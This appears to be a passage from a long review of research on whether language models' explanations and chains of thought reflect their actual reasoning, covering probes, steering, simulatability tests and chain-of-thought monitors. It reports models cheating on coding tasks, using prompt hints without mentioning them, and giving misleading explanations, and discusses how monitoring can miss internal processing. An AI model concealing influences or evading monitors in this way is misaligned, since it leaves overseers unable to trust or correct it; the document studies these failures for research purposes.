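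They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with "..." or with an argument for the wrong answer, and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain from reasoning, which is the average:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Average gain | Changed without reasoning (%) | Changed by wrong reasoning (%) |
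|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

Answers were easiest to predict on the two tasks where reasoning hardly changed accuracy, as the post-hoc account implies. But on the sport task, answers were fairly predictable from the start even though reasoning helped. The pattern also does not hold within the logic task, where the larger Gemma 2 gained the most from reasoning and had the most predictable answers.

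Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by steering the model. They added the direction to the model's activations at every token it wrote, or subtracted it to push towards "no". Steering changed more answers than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, especially in the larger models. In one case the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and used this to justify the wrong answer. In another it correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

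Cox and colleagues take these coherent mistakes as evidence that steering changed the model's answer, not its general ability to reason. However, a judge model classified 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered responses as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so steering was often disruptive. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced the answer directly. They would have to stop steering before the answer to show that a commitment made before the reasoning carries through to the end.

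The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. In GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, a probe reached an AUC above 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and even there, steering changed answers barely more often than the unrelated pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that training leads such models to rely more on what they write.

### A settled answer or a first guess

An answer that a probe finds at the start of the reasoning may be only a guess that the model then checks. If the check confirms the guess, the probe's confidence stays high throughout, as it would if the reasoning had no function.

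One of R1's responses shows that an early answer can still change. The question was about the output of a line of code in Python 3. R1's probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model discussed how the versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that early answers can be revised, since wrong reasoning often overturned them. This doesn't prove that the models were checking anything, because a careful checker would have rejected the wrong reasoning. The larger Gemma 2's performance on the sport task is a better reason for caution. The probe predicted the model's answers with an AUC of 0.956, but 52% of the model's correct answers changed when the researchers removed the reasoning. The model evidently had information that it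 turned into the right answer only after writing something.

A high rate of successful prediction can also hide useful corrections. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 85 of 100 questions, and its reasoning corrects six wrong guesses and spoils one right one. The guess matches the final answer 93 times, so the reasoning looks almost irrelevant. But the model now gets 90 right and makes a third fewer errors. Researchers need to look separately at the questions where the first guess was wrong to detect this improvement.

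Some measures of whether reasoning was needed have the opposite problem. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare the probability *p* that a model gives its answer after reasoning with the probability *q* that it gives the same answer without. Their measure of necessity is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

If both probabilities are 0.9, necessity is 0. If *q* drops to 0.01 and *p* stays at 0.9, necessity rises to 0.96, which makes sense because the model would almost never have given that answer directly. But if *p* is 0.999 and *q* is 0.9, necessity is 0.98, even though the model would usually have given the same answer without reasoning. The measure is therefore hard to interpret without the two probabilities.

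### What a late explanation can still add

An explanation adds nothing to accuracy when the early answer is already final. If that answer is only a guess, the most reasoning can add is the number of wrong guesses it corrects minus the number of right ones it makes wrong. R1's early stopping suggests the size of this gain. If a model gets 90% of questions right with full reasoning, keeping 97% of that accuracy means getting about 87% right, so the text after the stopping point adds about 3 percentage points.

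An explanation can also help someone decide whether to trust an answer it didn't improve. Ye and Durrett checked whether InstructGPT's explanations on the invented facts matched the passage. In 89.6% of cases where the model explained after answering, either the answer was right and the explanation matched the passage, or the answer was wrong and the explanation didn't match. The explanations hadn't raised accuracy on this test, but a reader who compared them with the passage could have caught most of the wrong answers.

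This worked because the passage contained every fact needed for the check. Whether an explanation logically supported the answer was a much poorer guide to whether the answer was correct. Of the explanations InstructGPT wrote after answering, 95.2% supported its answer, but only 54.8% of those answers were correct.

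## Readers who feel they understand

Readers often have no passage to check an explanation against. Whether they accept it then depends partly on whether they feel they understand it, and people can misjudge how well they understand even household objects.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote explanations of four of them in which each step had to lead to the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding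 again.

Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) reports that people's ratings of their own understanding dropped strongly across several studies, and that people were often shocked by their own ignorance. The later ratings covered only what people had known at the start, not what the expert had just told them.

People judged their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) and stories (such as film plots) much more accurately. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the drop as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. If people were overconfident about everything, they should have overrated their knowledge of all of these. The contrast may be less sharp, though, because *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion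 of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found the illusion for familiar film plots.

Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People may think they know how an object works when they are only reading the information off the object in front of them. They may also confuse levels of explanation, so that someone who knows that brakes stop a car feels they understand how the brake lines and pads do it. An explanation has no obvious end point, so it is harder for people to test their knowledge of a mechanism than of a capital city. Finally, people rarely explain how things work, so they have little experience of failing to do so.

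Ordinary language may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves carry sound. Someone who can operate the speaker may rate their understanding highly because they are answering an easier question than the researcher meant.

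### What makes the ratings fall

Ratings could fall because people think harder about the subject, or just because they rate it twice. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, tested the first possibility with 100 people and eight mental disorders, including depression and schizophrenia. Half explained each disorder, and the other half listed as many of its characteristics as they could. Only the people who explained the disorders lowered their ratings.

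In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain one thing and then rate their understanding of six. In the first experiment, ratings of a device fell whether people had explained that device or a different one. The next two experiments added a comparison group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. In the last experiment, the six items also came from different fields. They included how a zip works, how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American.

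The table shows average ratings on the seven-point scale:

| Topics | Task between the ratings | What people rated | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | Explain each disorder | The same disorders | 2.98 | 2.31 | −0.67 |
| Mental disorders | List characteristics | The same disorders | 2.97 | 3.02 | +0.05 |
| Devices | Explain one device | That device | 3.47 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
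| Devices | Explain one device | Five other devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | −0.44 |
| Devices | Copy a text | All six devices | 3.56 | 3.37 | −0.19 |
| Mixed topics | Explain one item | That item | 4.07 | 3.86 | −0.21 |
| Mixed topics | Explain one item | Five other items | 4.01 | 3.59 | −0.42 |
| Mixed topics | Copy a text | All six items | 4.10 | 3.95 | −0.15 |

Ratings fell even after people copied a text about a bedroom, which can't expose gaps in their knowledge of zips, so part of the usual drop probably comes from rating the same thing twice. Explaining lowered ratings further, but on the mixed topics, they fell by twice as much for items people hadn't explained as for the one they had. The drop for the explained item was hardly larger than the drop after copying. This conflicts with the standard account, in which people lose confidence because they discover a gap in their knowledge, since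 discovering a gap in what they know about zips should give them no reason to doubt what they know about snow.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that people generalise from one failure and conclude that they know less than they thought about many things. This fits the results, but the explaining group had 119 people and the copying group had 145, so people who found explaining hard or unpleasant may have dropped out. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in the experiment where more people seem to have left, the opposite of what they would expect if dropouts had produced it.

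A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Someone who rates their knowledge of snow lower after failing to explain a zip may have known a lot about snow. To count the change as what Lombrozo calls corrective learning, researchers also need to test what people know.

### Mechanisms and reasons

The kind of explanation people give also matters. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each person then explained, step by step, how two of the policies would work. Average ratings of understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

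In a second experiment, 47 people explained how policies would work and 65 gave reasons for supporting or opposing them. Giving reasons lowered people's ratings of their own understanding much less than explaining did, and the small drop came mainly from people who couldn't think of any reason. Fernbach and colleagues point out that reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles. For example, someone can say that a flat tax is fair without knowing what it would do to government revenue. To explain how the tax would work, they would have to say who would pay more, who would pay less and how people would respond.

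Fernbach and colleagues also found that people took more moderate positions after explaining mechanisms. In the first experiment, their average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28 points. In the third, people with the strongest views were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group if they had explained a mechanism than if they had given reasons. Other psychologists did not find these effects on positions and donations when they repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and the third with 343. Explaining a mechanism still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood a policy, but it didn't moderate their positions on it.

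### Explanations from someone else

Readers can follow an explanation without being able to supply every step themselves, as they would have to if they were writing it. The text gives them any steps they are missing, so they may mistake understanding that depends on the text for their own. This resembles Keil's first proposed cause.

Zeveney and Marsh describe a 2015 experiment by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet for explanations made people more confident that they could explain other things they hadn't looked up. Meyers and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect when people tried to explain something themselves, which lowered their confidence about unrelated things.

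*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to answers, including from AI, will make illusions of understanding more common, especially when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites Rozenblit and Keil to support the claim that people who watch an explanation are especially likely to overestimate what they understand. But Rozenblit and Keil mainly showed what happens when people write explanations, so their experiments are only indirect evidence for that claim.

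In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues tested how people without a technical background understood an AI system. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. They used a spreadsheet-like display that showed how much each feature of a case had raised or lowered the system's prediction. Each display explained a single prediction, so participants had to work out from several explanations how the system behaved in general. The explanations gave them a sense that they understood the whole system, but they felt less sure of this once the researchers examined their understanding.

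In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

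Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a reader's confidence can be wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A reader who is 70% confident in every answer estimates the model's overall accuracy correctly but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If fluent explanations raise the reader's confidence to 85% for every answer, the reader still can't tell them apart and now overestimates the model's accuracy. A useful explanation would raise confidence in the right answers and lower it in the wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

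In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. They warn that this may make readers worse at catching errors. They also note that expertise matters. Technical vocabulary might convince a layperson that a diagnosis is sound, while a doctor could notice faulty reasoning or an invented fact in the same text.

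According to Ylikoski, the feeling of understanding signals to people that they know enough and can stop looking for more information. This is usually helpful, because nobody has time to understand everything fully. But someone reading a model's explanation may stop checking as soon as it makes sense to them, and a well-written explanation of a wrong answer can make sense quickly.

### Do models overrate what they understand?

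A researcher could ask a language model to rate its understanding of zips, explain them and rate its understanding again. Any change would be hard to interpret, because by the second rating the model has both written the explanation and read it as input. If the rating falls, writing the explanation may have exposed a gap, but if it rises, the model's own fluent text may have raised it. To separate the effects of writing and reading, the researcher could show the same explanation to a copy of the model that hadn't written it. They would also need to test what the model can do, because the second rating could be more or less accurate than the first.

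In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could both define and use concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

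The models in that study usually defined concepts correctly but often failed to recognise examples of them, write new ones or edit existing ones to fit. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme this well can almost always recognise one, so examiners can reasonably take the explanation as a sign of wider ability. It was a much weaker sign for these models. They are now several generations old, and newer models may fail less often, but a model's ability to use a concept still needs a separate test, even when its explanation is correct.

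### Prediction instead of a feeling

Ylikoski argues that understanding is an ability, not an experience. People show that they understand something by controlling it, predicting what it will do or saying what would happen if things were different. Someone who understands a model's answer should therefore be able to predict its answers to similar questions.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test of explanations on this idea. Suppose a model decides that a man in his forties doesn't have heart disease, and explains that his age makes it unlikely. A second patient is identical except that he is in his sixties. Someone who knew only the first answer would probably expect the model to say no again, but someone who had also read the explanation would have a reason to expect a yes.

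The researchers used seven datasets, most of them records of real people or business contacts. The questions in the first six were whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, and whether a bank's marketing would succeed. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about a car that can't avoid hitting someone. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs.

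The model under test answered the first question and explained its answer, either before or after giving it. Five other language models then predicted how it would answer the second question. Each predicted once from the two questions and the first answer, and again after also reading the explanation.

The same simulatability gain means more when there is less room to improve, so the researchers divide it by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

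NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, suppose that predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% of the time with one. Then

NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30.

The explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% would also give an NSG of 0.30, although it would mean only three more correct predictions in a hundred. NSG is also a net figure, so in the first example, out of 100 predictions, explanations might have corrected 14 wrong ones and spoiled five right ones.

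The choice of the second question matters. Earlier researchers sometimes changed questions by inserting random words or having a model rewrite them. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method on the breast cancer data, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details. If the second question is too different from the first, even an accurate explanation may not help a reader predict the answer. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

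### How much the explanations helped

Explanations from each of the 18 models made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. The result was similar when the predictors read the model's chain of thought instead of an explanation written for users.

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for the diabetes questions but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and data the explanations didn't help or made predictions worse. NSG rose steadily with model size across six Qwen3 models, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Having models reason for longer made little difference.

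Even a perfect explanation wouldn't allow perfect prediction, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. To measure this, the researchers had two models answer every second question many times. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 91.0% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The actual figures were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistent answers explain less than half of the shortfall.

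These gains don't show that the models were reporting how they had reached their answers. Any sensible explanation might help a predictor by pointing out which features of a patient usually matter. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family:

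| Family of the model that answered | Its own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did in every family, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from the other models, which knew only the question and the answer, provided 88–95% of the benefit. If predictors start at 70% accuracy, even the largest difference in the table is only about 1.3 more correct predictions in a hundred. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a reasonable justification for the answer, whichever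 model writes it.

The cause of the remaining difference is also unclear. A model that reasons before answering can draw on that reasoning when it explains itself. The Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of introspection. Each model's own habits of judgment might also explain the advantage. A model that usually gives cholesterol a lot of weight may mention it whenever it explains a diagnosis, which would help a predictor even if the model had no access to how it reached that particular answer. Researchers could test this by showing a model its own earlier answer as if another model had given it. If the resulting explanation helped a predictor just as much, introspection wouldn't be needed to explain the advantage.

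### Explanations that mislead

Explanations can also make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to continue again if the men and women changed places. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men.

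Both choices spare the women, and the explanation doesn't mention gender. One pair of answers can't prove that gender was the reason, since a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes a random change less likely. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect anything, because the principle is familiar and fits the choice.

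To look for signs that models were generally hiding social bias, the researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when each feature changed and when it didn't. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when sex, race or age changed. They were 40% or 60% more common when education changed (the paper's figures conflict). In the breast cancer data, they were 83% more common when radiation therapy changed. They were about equally common whether or not the degree of malignancy changed, even though it influenced the answers most.

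Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing their use of relevant features. That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but particular cases, such as the dilemma, could still involve hidden bias. An average improvement is of limited help to someone deciding whether to rely on one explanation if around one in fourteen is highly misleading and nothing in the text shows which ones are.

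### Limits and objections

Most of the questions came from tables of data with a few clearly defined features, and all had two possible answers. A similar case is much easier to define for a list of patient details than for a legal argument or a computer program. Mayne and colleagues show that the method can work on other yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, but they don't have a way to apply it to free text.

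The predictors were also language models, not people. The test shows that the explanations contain useful information, but people may miss it, or may find the explanations so convincing that they stop thinking about the case. Stronger predictors could also do better without explanations, which would leave less for explanations to add. None of the models had an obvious reason to mislead anyone, so the results may not hold for a model that is concealing misconduct.

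An explanation can also help readers predict a model's answers without being faithful to how the model reached them. Suppose a model relies on a patient's chest pain but its explanation mentions problems during exercise. If the two usually change together in real patients, the explanation will often lead to the right prediction while naming the wrong cause. Using real records makes the questions more natural, but it also preserves these correlations. Naming the wrong cause matters more to someone trying to correct how the model makes decisions than to someone who only wants to predict what it will do with ordinary patients.

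Herrewijnen and colleagues have broader doubts about tests of faithfulness. They point out that models can give different answers to the same question, and that even removing a comma can change an answer. So if an answer changes when a test changes a patient's age, age may not be the reason. They also criticise tests that delete words from a question, since a model may be able to answer from general knowledge without them. For example, some models still judge whether a text is positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

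Mayne and colleagues' method avoids some of these problems. It replaces details with realistic alternatives instead of deleting them, and they got similar results when they varied their prompts. They recorded only one answer per question in the main test, but their repeated runs suggest that inconsistency wasn't the main source of error. Inconsistency matters more when someone is judging a single explanation, as in the dilemma about the men and women.

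Another objection is that asking for an explanation may change the decision it is supposed to explain. Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain their answers throughout, and the models might have decided differently if they had given only an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also adopt Sarkar's argument that models can't report how they reached their answers. A model's own explanations have an advantage over another model's, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but the advantage is small and could have other causes.

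Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability separately, because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records, whether or not it determined the model's view. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong here, because the doctor relies on the records rather than on the model's account of its reasoning.

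A recommended way to find out whether explanations help is to compare people's decisions with and without them, measuring accuracy, confidence, time and workload. Explanations might make people more confident in every answer without helping them spot the wrong ones. This experiment could reveal that problem, but a test with language models as predictors would miss it.

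## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Developers also have language models read other models' reasoning and flag possible misconduct. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or have a person review it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In its experiments, GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, for cheating on programming tasks.

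Models often write about such cheating openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", which Korbak and colleagues give as examples. But a monitor can find only what the model writes down, and many researchers assume that this text reveals a lot about the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

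### What an overseer can infer

Suppose a company has a model check expense claims. The model approves one after writing that the hotel cost £180 a night, the limit is £200, and the claim is therefore within the rules. What an overseer can learn from this reasoning depends on why writing it helps the model.

On the content account, the approval depends on the two figures. If the limit is really £150, the overseer can infer that this mistake led to the approval, and that correcting the model's copy of the rules should prevent similar mistakes. They can't infer that nothing else mattered, because the content account requires only that the text contain something the answer depends on. The claimant's seniority, for example, may also have influenced the model without appearing in the text.

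On the computation account, writing gave the model room for calculations that the text needn't describe. The overseer can infer that the model benefited from the extra processing, but harmless text isn't evidence that the processing was harmless. For example, when DeepSeek V3 solved equations with the help of dots, a reader couldn't learn its method from the dots.

If cueing explains the gain, the request led the model to use a familiar procedure of stating the cost and the limit and comparing them. The overseer can infer that the model knows what such a check looks like. The tidy layout doesn't show that this check is sound, because a faulty one could look the same.

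On the post-hoc account, the model decided to approve the claim before it mentioned the hotel, just as DeepSeek-R1 often settled on answers to easy questions before explaining them, and the text only justifies that decision. The overseer can still compare the text with the receipt and the rules, and if both figures are right, the claim is within the limit whatever caused the approval. But they can't tell from the text why the model approved the claim, or whether it would reject one for £220.

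Liu and colleagues propose tests that distinguish some of these cases. Their measure of necessity compares an answer's probability with and without the reasoning. It should be high under the content and computation accounts but near zero under the post-hoc account. They also replace the reasoning with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem, which should make the answer less likely under the content account but not under the computation account. Finally, they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the answer becomes less likely, the model was relying on the exact wording, and a reader may have misunderstood how the reasoning affected the answer.

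To check these tests, Liu and colleagues trained a version of a 7-billion-parameter model to have each problem. One version received the answer with the question and wrote out reasoning anyway. The tests mostly distinguished the versions, though some signals weakened as training continued. The tests don't address the cueing account, because they change the reasoning and not the request for it. A model can also pass all of them and still leave something that influenced its answer out of its reasoning.

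### Why a gain doesn't certify an explanation

An overseer can't tell from a gain in accuracy which account is right, because the content, computation and cueing accounts all predict a gain. The gain is also an average over many questions, while the overseer often has to judge a single answer. Suppose that reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% and never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 80 right with reasoning, but it would have got 60 of those right without it. The reasoning therefore wasn't needed for three-quarters of the correct answers, and the gain doesn't show which ones.

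The overseer may also care about something other than the task on which researchers measured the gain. For example, a model that checks expense claims might need to write out its sums to get them right. That would be a good reason to think the written sums affect its answers, but not to conclude that the model ignored who submitted the claim.

### Hints that models don't mention

The best-known evidence that explanations leave out real causes comes from experiments with hints. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and three colleagues, compared similar questions that differed in a feature meant to bias the model. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that disputes how much such results prove, the feature affected the models' answers but their reasoning never mentioned it. A reader would have seen an argument for the answer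 but no sign of the feature's influence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on models trained to reason. The prompt in such a test contains a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model gives the hinted answer when it otherwise wouldn't, researchers conclude that it used the hint and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found that these models also often used hints without mentioning them.

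How often models disclose a hint depends on the kind of hint. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined these tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It reports that Anthropic had found that models disclosed a hint like the professor's opinion 60% of the time, but disclosed code that appeared to grade the answer 0% of the time. METR also found that small details of how the hint was presented affected disclosure, so neither figure is a stable property of a model.

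Training models to reason may make disclosure more likely. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, had a monitorability score of 81.7% on the professor hint. A Qwen model more than twice its size, without reasoning training, scored 43.9%.

Some of the apparent concealment comes from the design of the tests. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer 198 multiple-choice science questions twice without hints. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the researchers had added a hint before the second attempt, they could have mistaken these 16 answers for undisclosed use of the hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that a model can also guess after ruling out one or two options. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes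 another part of the apparent unfaithfulness to reasoning that is merely incomplete.

A more basic objection is that the hints are too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, without writing about it. These experiments show that a model's reasoning can omit an influence that takes no work to process, but not whether it would omit something the model had to work out.

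This objection limits what the experiments show, but they are still relevant because some of the behaviour that overseers worry about is just as simple. METR gives the example of a model that considers a protected characteristic, such as race, when it reviews a CV, and expects that this may not be detectable in the reasoning.

### Hints that take work to use

METR therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers paired the hints with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. All the answers were whole numbers, so the model was very unlikely to guess them. The researchers also had each model decode the hints without writing any reasoning, and classed a hint as requiring reasoning if the model gave the hint's answer a probability of 1% or less.

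In 21,272 runs with hints that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint. METR's standard for faithfulness here is looser than Anthropic's. Suppose the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model has misreported where the idea came from, but METR counts the reasoning as faithful because it shows the calculation. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it acknowledged the hint, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex hints.

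METR argues that overseers should treat a chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses, not as a report on its thinking. A monitor then only needs the scratchpad to contain enough evidence to reveal the behaviour. To test this, METR gave OpenAI's o3 a problem and a model's reasoning and answer, but not the hint, and had it judge whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the hint was so easy that the model didn't need to write about it. A reader who sees several failed attempts followed by an unexplained correct answer can suspect outside help without knowing where it came from.

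The experiment was artificial in ways that probably made detection easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR had to strongly instruct the models to use them, which sometimes produced odd reasoning. The runs with hints also had different prompts from the runs without them, and used problems the model couldn't solve rather than ones it could. The detector may have relied partly on these differences, which wouldn't exist in ordinary use. METR says it didn't design the experiment to establish whether monitoring works in any real setting.

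Even a detector this accurate could be hard to use when cheating is rare. If one run in 1,000 involved cheating, in 100,000 runs the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 cheating runs but also flag about 3,800 honest ones. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again after a flag.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

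METR's results on the harder hints fit the position that Korbak and colleagues had set out a month earlier. They argue that hard enough tasks force a transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. The second claim is an observation about current models, which learn from human writing and tend to use words in the usual way when they reason, but the design of transformers doesn't guarantee it.

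Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave open whether all of them do. People are giving models more responsibility, and a model with enough of it could do serious damage without much thought. Models can also do more and more without written reasoning, so fewer tasks will require it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring can fail even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer.

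When a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring is much better at raising suspicion than at ruling out misbehavior. If a model writes "Let's hack", its overseer has good reason to look closer. But if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the model may have behaved well or may have done the relevant processing internally. Korbak and colleagues warn that relying on the absence of suspicious reasoning could create a false sense of safety.

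### Measuring monitorability

Faithfulness tests measure monitorability only indirectly, so OpenAI developed more direct tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt or the model's surroundings, and the monitor has to find evidence that the change influenced the model. The hint experiments are of this type.
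- In a process test, the model gives a correct answer and the monitor has to find evidence of a valid route to it.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to detect a property that researchers have established separately, such as cheating on a programming task that can't be done honestly.

OpenAI also compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Without this comparison, a high score could be misleading, because a monitor might do just as well by reading only the actions.

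Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962 = 0.955. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0 because it would clear no good cases. Flagging half of all cases at random would score 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, which makes it useful for comparing monitors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would face.

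### Which steps matter

A person reviewing a model's reasoning may want to know which steps led to the answer. In one geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both statements look like routine checks, but only the second affected how likely the model was to reach its final answer. It raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

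Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it ended with the same answer. They call the effect of a step its advantage:

advantage = *P*(same answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − *P*(same answer | reasoning before the step).

They classed a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. They then tested whether language models could identify these steps from the text alone.

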